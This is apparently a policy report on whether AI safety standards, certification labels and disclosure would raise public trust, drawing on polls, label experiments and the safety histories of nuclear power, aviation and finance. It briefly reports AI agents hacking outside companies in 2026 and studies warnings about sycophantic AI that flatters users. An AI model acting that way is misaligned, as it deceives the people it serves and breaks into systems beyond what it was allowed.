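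Support for a rule does not show that the rule would create trust. Vigers and Lall report a survey in which Americans chose either to keep rules for AI safety and data security or to develop AI as fast as possible. Among those who preferred rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. The most likely explanation is that distrust leads people to want rules.

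Hypothetical questions about trust have a similar weakness. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people in 17 of the countries they surveyed about assurance in both 2022 and 2024. The share who said assurances would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%, while the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%. In Britain, too, the share who said laws would reassure them rose as concern about AI grew. Answers to these questions may therefore partly measure how anxious people are now. Respondents also don't have to act on their answers, and someone whose deep distrust would ease only slightly can truthfully say yes.

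Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. In the Melbourne study, 65% agreed that the industry should regulate AI and 64% agreed that a dedicated independent regulator should. When Navigator Research had Americans choose three bodies from a list, only 21% chose AI companies. The two polls covered different populations, so the question format may not explain the whole gap. In the Melbourne study, most people in the United Arab Emirates agreed that AI regulation was needed, and most also agreed that there was already too much of it, which may be another sign of this habit. Someone could hold both views, but most people probably hadn't thought them through.

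A standard can raise trust only among people who hear about it, directly or through someone they rely on. In the Melbourne study, 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any, although the EU had already adopted the AI Act. Even fewer people would presumably know about a technical standard for companies.

The same study provides the strongest statistical evidence in favour of standards. The researchers modelled what predicts trust in AI across all 47 countries, with higher numbers meaning stronger links. Institutional factors scored 0.62, expected benefits 0.23 and knowledge of AI 0.11, while concern about risks scored −0.08.

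The model cannot show that better rules would produce more trust, because it only compares people's answers to different questions in the same survey. Its institutional factor combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate with the belief that governments, technology companies and others will use AI in the public interest. The second belief is close to trust in AI itself. Although at most 17% of people knew of a law or policy, 43% considered the safeguards adequate, so many must have been judging rules they had never heard of. A generally favourable view of AI would explain both their answer and their trust.

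The timing and sampling of the polls matter less. Quinnipiac's poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have increased support for standards. But in the 2025 survey described by Vigers and Lall, 80% of Americans already preferred keeping safety and security rules even if AI developed more slowly. Just Capital did not draw its sample at random, so its 55% is a rougher estimate than AP-NORC's results, which come from a randomly recruited panel. Sampling error of a few points would not change the finding that most people want standards, but it could easily undermine a claim that slightly more than half would trust AI more after a slowdown.

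### Familiarity and national optimism

People who use AI tend to trust it more. Vigers and Lall report that 46% of AI users trust it at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action* describes a survey of 3,727 UK adults in which trust and optimism were closely linked to regular use. People may distrust AI because they don't know it well. If so, trust will grow with use whatever happens to standards.

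But trust has not risen as use has spread. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on two surveys of about 5,000 US adults each. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, but confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. Gallup found a similar pattern. The share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, but trust in business fell in the second year. The simplest way to reconcile these results is that people who already trusted AI were the first to use it. Use may still have made some people more trusting while other influences cancelled out the effect.

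Regular users also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from a randomly recruited panel of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Among heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 29% expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used it, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Yet 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Just Capital's survey, 72% of daily users said a slowdown would increase their trust, compared with 55% overall.

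Politics also seems to affect trust in AI. Between the two Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Neither familiarity nor any new standard would explain this reversal. A Republican had replaced a Democrat as president in the meantime, which may have changed how each side felt about AI and the companies behind it.

National optimism explains more of the differences in trust between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were more trusting even after accounting for age and education. They suggest that AI offers these countries greater relative benefits and opportunities. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because online surveys in poorer countries mainly reach urban and educated people, as Stanford HAI notes of Nigeria.

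Stricter law does not explain the differences in trust between countries. In the Melbourne study, 73% of Indians considered their country's safeguards for AI adequate, compared with 33% of Germans, even though Germany was covered by the AI Act and India had no comparable law. Germans may expect more of a regulator, or they may be judging how the law works in practice, but a government that copied German rules could not count on Indian levels of trust. These comparisons do not prove that standards are useless, because the results would look much the same if standards raised trust a little in every country but culture or economic prospects mattered far more.

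### Jobs and other concerns

Even a perfect safety standard would not address some of the public's worries about AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. An AI system that passes every safety test can still put people out of work, and a more reliable system may replace them sooner.

How much people worry about jobs relative to safety depends on the survey question. When Just Capital asked supporters of a pause which concern they most wanted it to address, 21% named data privacy and security, 20% named safety, loss of control or harm, and only 10% named job losses. That question favours safety, because a pause to evaluate models would do little for employment. Navigator Research asked for people's two greatest concerns about AI in general. Safety and security came first at 44%, followed by the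 economy and effects on society, such as fake content and dependence on AI, at 35% each. The economic option included a stock market bubble and a crash as well as job losses, so the 35% does not measure concern about jobs alone.

Standards could thus address the most common concern in both surveys, as well as concern about privacy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll, 69% of Americans expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next decade, compared with 58% who expected harm to jobs. Using AI does not seem to ease concern about jobs. In the poll, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected harm to jobs, although heavy users were far more positive about AI's effect on the country.

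Fear for jobs may partly explain the recent fall in trust among young Americans. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while their trust in businesses' use of AI fell by ten points. Both changes may have a common cause, such as a more negative view of technology companies in general, and Gallup did not ask people why they had lost trust. But if fear for jobs is responsible, companies could meet every safety standard and still not regain these people's trust. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make both human control of AI and the protection of workers a high priority. Safety standards can help keep AI under human control, but protecting workers depends mainly on employment and welfare policy.

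## What experiments show about labels, certificates and disclosure

Experiments can measure how a standard changes people's trust, while surveys rely on people's predictions of that change. Researchers show a certificate to randomly chosen participants, then compare their trust in an AI system with that of participants who saw the same system without the certificate.

### Whether labels raise trust

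In an early study of AI labels, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 people in Switzerland. Labels increased respondents' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The labels seemed to ease worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well a system would perform.

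Later experiments have had conflicting results. The most positive come from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with fictional AI systems. The largest included 846 people, recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated a system that screened job applications or one that recommended music. About half saw a certification label and read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. On a seven-point scale, trust in the system's competence averaged 5.06 with the label and 4.27 without it, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Intention to use the system averaged 4.04 with the label, only about the neutral midpoint of the scale, and 3.40 without it. The label worked about equally well for hiring and for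 music, unlike in the Swiss study.

The design probably inflates the effect. Participants in the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which few companies would advertise, so the difference combines the benefit of having a label with the harm of visibly lacking one. The effect also varied a lot between experiments. The same simple label raised trust in the same hiring system's competence by 0.95 points in the first experiment, with 128 participants, and by 2.06 points in the second, with 232. Both samples were volunteers reached through social media and direct messages, so the 846-person experiment is the better guide.

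*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study (its analysis plan was fixed in advance), found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Explained or Certified?* (Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues, 2025) tested seals alongside explanations of an AI system. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, neither significantly raised trust, even in combination, but participants who got both understood the facts about the system best.

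One possible explanation for the conflict is a "trust tipping point". As *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes it, a label can raise trust in a system that seems doubtful but adds nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough. In the version in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels also do little to raise trust in systems that seem very untrustworthy. The unlabelled systems in the British experiment scored near the middle of the scale, which left room for labels to raise the scores. The text beside a label may matter too, because a statement that experts have checked a system gives people more information than an unfamiliar symbol.

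Participants in these label experiments also had little at stake. They imagined applying for a job through a fictional system and said whether they would use it. What people say about trusting AI often differs from what they do, so a company cannot use a higher stated intention to predict how many customers a certificate would bring.

### Who certifies

Who issues a certificate seems to matter more than most of its contents. In two experiments, 203 German participants judged certificates that differed in several features at once. The certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness most. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, while self-certification and codes of conduct had hardly any. For high-risk uses, participants found a certificate for the AI application itself more convincing than one for the company's development process or management system.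 For low-risk uses, they found certificates for the management system most convincing.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, compared several kinds of reassurance by asking 340 US patients to choose between imaginary versions of a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and picked the device they would trust more. The table shows how much each label change raised the chance that patients would pick the device.

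| Change to the label | Effect on trust, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adds a regulator's approval | 19.3 |
| Reports high instead of low accuracy | 16.6 |
| Adds that a health care provider checks the results | 15.5 |
| Adds the benefit over usual care | 14.1 |
| Asks patients to opt in to data sharing instead of opting out | 9.0 |
| Adds an endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 |
| Reports external instead of internal validation | 2.8 |
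| Promises proactive instead of reactive safety auditing | 0.1 |

A regulator's approval had more than twice the effect of an endorsement by experts, even though Americans say in polls that they would rather trust independent experts than a new federal agency to regulate AI. Patients may already know roughly what approval involves because medicines need it. The participants may also trust medical regulators more than most people do, because they came from a register of volunteers for health research, and 78% of those who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. An AI safety body with no track record might not get the same response.

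Approval also mattered less when Zhu and colleagues asked patients which device they would rather use. On that question, approval added 13.3 points and a health care provider's checks added 17.9. Patients can evidently trust an approved device more and still want a doctor to check the result.

### Strict and weak labels

An experiment testing whether people trust a strict certificate more than a lenient one would ideally vary how many unsafe products the audit lets through. The closest substitutes are experiments that vary the grade on a label. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 participants hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants with a low, intermediate or high grade for data security and privacy. Participants trusted products with higher grades more. They trusted products without a label about as much as those with an intermediate grade, although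 they knew nothing about the security of the unlabelled products.

These were security labels for connected devices, so they offer only indirect evidence on the safety of AI models. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a more relevant label, a grade that combined seven European criteria for trustworthy AI. Among 100 participants, a higher grade again raised trust in a product, the intention to use it and the price participants thought it was worth. It did not improve their opinion of the brand, so certifying products may do little for an AI company's reputation.

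Participants in the 2025 experiment could easily have guessed its purpose, because each saw all three grades and rated their trust each time. Labels in words produced more trust than traffic-light graphics with the same information, but participants would pay more for a higher grade when a graphic displayed it. A company free to design its own label could therefore choose whichever format suited its aims.

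It is easier to understand a grade than to judge how carefully someone awarded it. In the heartbeat experiment, external validation added only 2.8 points of trust. External validation means that the developer tested the device on patients outside the group used to build it, which is much better evidence that the device will work for new patients than a test within that group. The experiment compared two versions of the validation line rather than its presence and absence, but that alone does not explain the low figure, because the accuracy line also had two versions and added 16.6 points.

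People respond to details that reveal little about rigour. In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than a label without the list. The list showed what the certificate covered but not how strictly anyone had checked, and a lenient programme could print the same list. In their third experiment, the label also raised average agreement with statements about the system's goodwill and integrity from 3.75 to 4.69. One statement was "MyJob cares about my well-being", which an audit of a hiring program could not establish.

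Many people seem to want rigorous checks but have trouble recognising them. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues most wanted a seal to show that the AI system had been verified, yet they understood verification seals least. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups preferred independent certifiers, but the experts wanted new checks whenever a system changed, while the lay users preferred annual ones. An annual check could reassure the lay users even if the developer had replaced the model several times since that check.

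A label on one product can also make people think less of products without one. Participants in the third British experiment also rated a second system, which never had a label. Those who saw a label on the other system rated the second one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among those who saw no label. Customers are right to be wary of uncertified developers if most of them have failed a strict audit, but if they could not afford the audit, the label reduces trust in companies that may be just as safe.

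### When a certified system makes mistakes

A certificate could do harm if it made people stop checking a system that still errs. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted the system more if it had a certificate, with an average score of 3.53 compared with 3.19 without one. They were also less alert to possible errors, scoring 3.67 for vigilance compared with 3.87. Once people had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

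Trust in this experiment ended up following performance, as warranted trust should. People corrected their trust because they could see the system fail. But the early drop in vigilance could last when a system has faults that a single user rarely notices, such as unfair treatment of one group.

The evidence on over-reliance is incomplete. When the system was unreliable, people followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate. OwnYourAI counts this as more appropriate reliance, but people who followed more of the system's advice whether or not it was correct would show the same gain, and would also accept more of its mistakes.

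Brief experiments also cannot show how people's responses to a label change over months. People may stop noticing a familiar label, or they may learn to rely on one that has served them well. The participants also rated these systems without any competing news, whereas in ordinary life they would see the certificate alongside reports of AI agents that hacked outside companies. A serious accident with one certified product could also discredit every other product with the same label.

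### Disclosing the use of AI

Disclosing the use of AI at work can reduce trust, according to *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). The study included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, as reported in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the output or that the AI had only proofread the text.

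The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

These results do not imply that AI companies would lose trust by publishing safety tests. A professor who admits to using AI reveals a possible shortcut in work that students expected a person to do. Schilke's explanation is that such an admission can reduce trust more than honesty increases it. But an AI company's customers already know that its product is AI. A safety report shows them how well the company has done its own job, and the results may be good. The professor's situation is closer to that of a company reporting a bad test result or an accident.

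The larger loss of trust after exposure gives a company a reason to admit a fault itself, if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a company loses 18% of its customers' trust if it admits a fault and 30% if an outsider exposes it. If it cares only about trust, it does better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. Audits and whistleblower protections strengthen the incentive to disclose by making exposure more likely.

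The penalty for using AI may also shrink over time. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that UK adults considered a text less accurate if it was labeled as AI-generated. The effect was weaker among participants the researchers had first made more aware of AI-generated text, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the cause.

### Disclosing test results and flaws

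The heartbeat experiment provides the best evidence that people can use published test results. Its labels showed how often the device was right about patients who had the condition and about patients who did not, and high accuracy raised trust by 16.6 points. The effect was 22.0 points among patients with high health literacy (the ability to read and understand medical information) and 11.1 points among the rest. Patients could compare the devices because both labels gave the same measures in the same format, which is what a common disclosure standard would provide. Such comparisons are much harder when each AI developer chooses its own tests and presents the results in its own way.

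*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested the effect of disclosing sycophancy, a known flaw in which an AI system tends to flatter its users and agree with them. The experiment assigned 2,610 people to see either no label or one of three increasingly severe warnings. The mildest, which disclosed only that the system was AI, made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings, about sycophancy and its effects, reduced moral trust in the system by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so even the larger reductions were modest. People also became slightly less likely to say they would return to the system.

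The warnings had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced people. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,601 Americans, although the labels disclosed only the source of a message, not a flaw. People can think less of an AI system and still follow its advice. A standard that requires companies to disclose flaws therefore gives users little protection unless it also leads companies to fix them.

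The mild loss of trust is better news for companies deciding whether to be candid. An incident report might reduce trust more, because it describes harm that has already happened to someone, and people may react more strongly to that than to a general warning.

Proactive safety work added less trust than anything else tested in the heartbeat experiment. Trust moved by only 0.1 points when a label promised proactive rather than reactive safety auditing, and the margin of error makes a gain of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. Both versions mentioned auditing, so patients may still value audits themselves. The difference between looking for faults in advance and dealing with them afterwards may also have been too technical to notice on a crowded label. But a company that wants credit for prevention would probably do better to publish its results, such as higher accuracy, than to describe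 its procedures.

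## Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and finance

Unlike experiments on trust, which last minutes, an industry's safety scheme can run for decades. US nuclear power, aviation and stockbroking have each had a shared scheme long enough to provide a record of how much harm it prevented and how the public responded.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees describes what followed in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over a hundred interviews. As the title suggests, the utilities were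 motivated by the risk that an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to the commission, teams of about 20 people inspect each plant every two years. A third of the team are INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spend two weeks reviewing the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they examine maintenance, training and safety culture and watch operators in simulator exercises. INPO matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire experts a government agency could not afford.

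INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants that got a 1. At the time of the commission's report, about 40% of plants had a 1 and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4.

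A bad grade also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants with top grades. It requires utilities to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever chosen the second option. Since the utilities own the insurer, each has a financial interest in how well the others run their plants.

INPO has no legal authority over its members, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. That authority belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can shut them down. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote, explains that INPO can suspend an unresponsive member. If a utility fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO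 makes sure the NRC is informed.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became the best-known test of this arrangement. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections, met officials of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and wrote letters of increasing concern. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down, on 31 March 1987 according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. The company's president resigned in February 1988.

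At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, pressure from peers failed for more than two years before the shutdown. Criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) forced out the management only once the company needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to restart. The National Commission nevertheless treats Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO proved its power.

### Safer plants and secret grades

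US nuclear plants became safer after 1979. The National Commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. For 2025, 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the NRC's highest performance category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). However, INPO acknowledges in its part of the NRC's report that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

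It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts that the accident also led to more government regulation and tougher enforcement. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

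INPO's work has sometimes replaced government oversight. GAO found that in fiscal year 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar ones. Such inspections could also miss dangerous faults. One that the NRC carried out in 1984 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not detect the potential for the extensive equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC then switched to inspections that examined the hardware. Checking a company against AI management standards could likewise miss dangerous faults in its AI systems.

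The public cannot see INPO's grades or its inspection reports. INPO told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid, and would encourage them to aim for the minimum the rules required. The argument is plausible, because inspectors depend on what plant staff tell them. But GAO also found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not issue a public notice about a potential safety problem because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless.

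Secrecy also prevents critics from checking INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

INPO may now be losing influence over the industry. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to inspect plants less often, partly because its chair considered the industry's safety culture extremely robust. If the new companies stay out of INPO, the NRC will be relying on a safety culture that some of the industry does not share.

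### What the public thought of nuclear power

Polls on nuclear power mostly measure support for the technology, which is only indirect evidence of trust in the companies that run it. Supporters outnumbered opponents two to one in October 1978 and remained ahead in the months after Three Mile Island, according to Resources for the Future. Opposition to new plants then grew strongly in the early 1980s, IEEE Spectrum reports, just as INPO was beginning its inspections.

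The poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999) is the most revealing because it included a direct question about safety. In it, 60% of Americans believed nuclear plants had become safer. Yet half still thought a serious accident was likely at a US plant, the same share as in 1989, and support for nuclear energy had fallen ten points over the decade to 45%. Many people had evidently noticed the improvement but were not reassured by it.

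Poll results depend heavily on the wording of the question. In another poll from March 1999, cited by the American Physical Society, only 26% favoured building more plants. The two kinds of question may also explain why sources disagree about how the 1986 Chernobyl disaster affected public opinion. According to the American Physical Society's review, the disaster turned a vast majority of Americans against nuclear power, whereas Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* describes a slight dip in support and a rise in confidence in plant safety.

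Support recovered later, but for reasons that seem to have little to do with safety. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts it at 57% in 1994, 62% in 2010 and 61% in 2025. A majority was opposed only in 2016, when gas was relatively cheap. As late as 2019, only 47% of Americans thought nuclear plants were safe (Gallup, 2019).

The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found that 44% of people who considered energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. The survey also tested eight messages, four of them about safety. People rated the messages highly, but reading them raised strong support only from 30% to 33%. In the previous year's survey, one graph showing how reliably nuclear plants produce power had raised it from 29% to 44%. Bisconti, who advises on how to build support for nuclear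 energy, recommends against leading with safety because it may remind people of danger.

### Aviation: reports and targets

Aviation's confidential reporting system also began with an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

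In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards, sends out alerts and publishes many of the reports in a database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

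NASA's reporting system keeps confidential who made a mistake but lets everyone learn from it, whereas INPO withholds its findings from the public altogether. However, the reports can't be used to measure how safe flying is, because a rise in their number could mean that people are making more errors or that they are being more honest about them.

Two crashes in 1996 led to a more ambitious effort. A ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, and the crash of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island killed 230. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Airlines, aircraft makers, pilots' unions and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. CAST studied the causes of past accidents, chose the remedies likely to prevent the most deaths, and later searched data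 from safe flights for signs of trouble. It relied on its members to adopt the remedies voluntarily, although the FAA could make equipment or procedures compulsory.

Whether CAST met the goal depends on the measure. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by about 65% between September 1997 and September 2007, short of the target. The encyclopedia entry *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* gives CAST's own figure, an 83% fall in the fatality rate, which exceeds the target. A fatality rate gives more weight to accidents that kill many people, so both figures can be right. Still, a target is easier to meet if the industry can choose the measure afterward.

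CAST also had help from terrain warning systems, which alert pilots when a plane they are flying normally is about to hit the ground. By early 2008, no aircraft with a working system had ever had such an accident, according to AeroSafety World (2008). CAST promoted the systems, but the FAA also required them on airliners, so neither deserves all the credit.

Flying had become much safer long before CAST existed. The National Commission reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while flights increased at least tenfold. The accident rate per flight therefore fell by about 97%. Public trust then appears to have grown. Only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, and the growth in flights suggests that many more became willing later. Cheaper and faster travel must also have attracted them. Passengers may find it easier to trust airlines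 than nuclear plants because they, or people they know, have flown safely many times.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long let some employees of aircraft makers approve technical work on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough experts of its own. In 2011 the National Commission praised this practice at Boeing as an example of government and industry "sharing" experts. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

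In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development, but important FAA officials did not know this when they judged the plane's safety and the training its pilots needed. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Congressional investigators later criticised the FAA for delegating too much of its work to Boeing. They also revealed a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did this work reported possible undue pressure.

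The National Commission's report also describes a safer way to divide the work. After the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the US Navy created a certification programme called SUBSAFE. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group audits compliance. The Navy had not lost a certified submarine by the time of the report. Boeing, by contrast, employed both the people who wanted the plane finished and many of those who certified it.

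The failure also damaged trust in the FAA. After the second crash, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did. European regulators, who had relied heavily on the FAA's judgement, did their own review before letting it fly again.

### Finance: compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. It grew out of the reforms that followed the stock market crash of 1929. FINRA's *Our History* explains that Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to supervise the stock exchanges, which kept a role in policing their members. The Maloney Act of 1938 set up a similar arrangement for dealers who traded outside the exchanges, letting their associations register with the SEC as self-regulators.

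The SEC largely drafted the first version of the bill, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*. A committee of mostly large firms then worked on revisions, hoping to keep as much autonomy as possible. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939, and in 2007 it combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, according to JD Supra's *FINRA*.

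Membership was voluntary at first, but members could deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Since 1983 the law has required nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. Firms can escape a voluntary code's penalties by quitting, as Lenox noted, but a broker who leaves FINRA has to leave the business.

FINRA oversees about 3,500 firms and 620,000 brokers, according to Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026). It writes binding rules, investigates and fines members, and can expel a firm or bar a person from the industry for life. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

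Even these powers did not stop the largest fraud of the period. Irwin (2012) points out in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* that neither FINRA nor the SEC acted on Bernard Madoff's scheme until he confessed in 2008. FINRA could reply that Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business, which it did not regulate. But his brokerage firm was a FINRA member, and he had chaired the Nasdaq stock market when FINRA's predecessor owned it. Those credentials may have reassured the investors whom O'Neill uses as her example of misplaced trust.

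The SEC's supervision of FINRA has been weak at times. A consultants' report that Congress ordered after the financial crisis found that the SEC had no consistent measures for assessing FINRA, according to Financial Advisor. The legal scholar Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued that FINRA's structure and monopoly shield it from close oversight. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* reports that critics at a congressional hearing in March 2026 complained that FINRA is exempt from the freedom of information law that covers federal agencies. FINRA replied that it protects investors at no cost to taxpayers.

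Critics also disagree about whether FINRA does too much or too little. In 2023 the chair of a House subcommittee called it both too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). At the 2026 hearing, investors' advocates said that it favoured the industry. Rozen (2026), in *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*, reports that lawmakers from both parties questioned whether it should exist. The dispute is hard to settle because finance has no equivalent of an accident rate. More fines could mean that FINRA is catching more fraud or that brokers are committing more of it.

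### Which conditions AI meets

The three histories suggest four conditions under which an industry might police itself well.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible accident | Three Mile Island | The crashes of 1974 and 1996 | The 1929 crash | Hacking by AI agents, but no comparable disaster |
| Shared fate | Strong, through public opinion and insurance | Fairly strong | Weaker | Partial |
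| Agreed measures of failure | Emergency shutdowns, radiation exposure | Fatal accidents and deaths | None as clear | None |
| A regulator in reserve | Can close plants | Can ground planes | Can overrule FINRA | Legal powers in the EU, few in the US |

AI comes closest to meeting the first condition. An accident does not have to kill many people to change an industry; Three Mile Island changed nuclear power even though the reactor's containment held. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 preceded a public agreement among rival executives that development should slow. But in an interview for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), former US Department of Homeland Security official Nick Reese argues that people still tolerate significant AI failures in a way they would never tolerate airline crashes.

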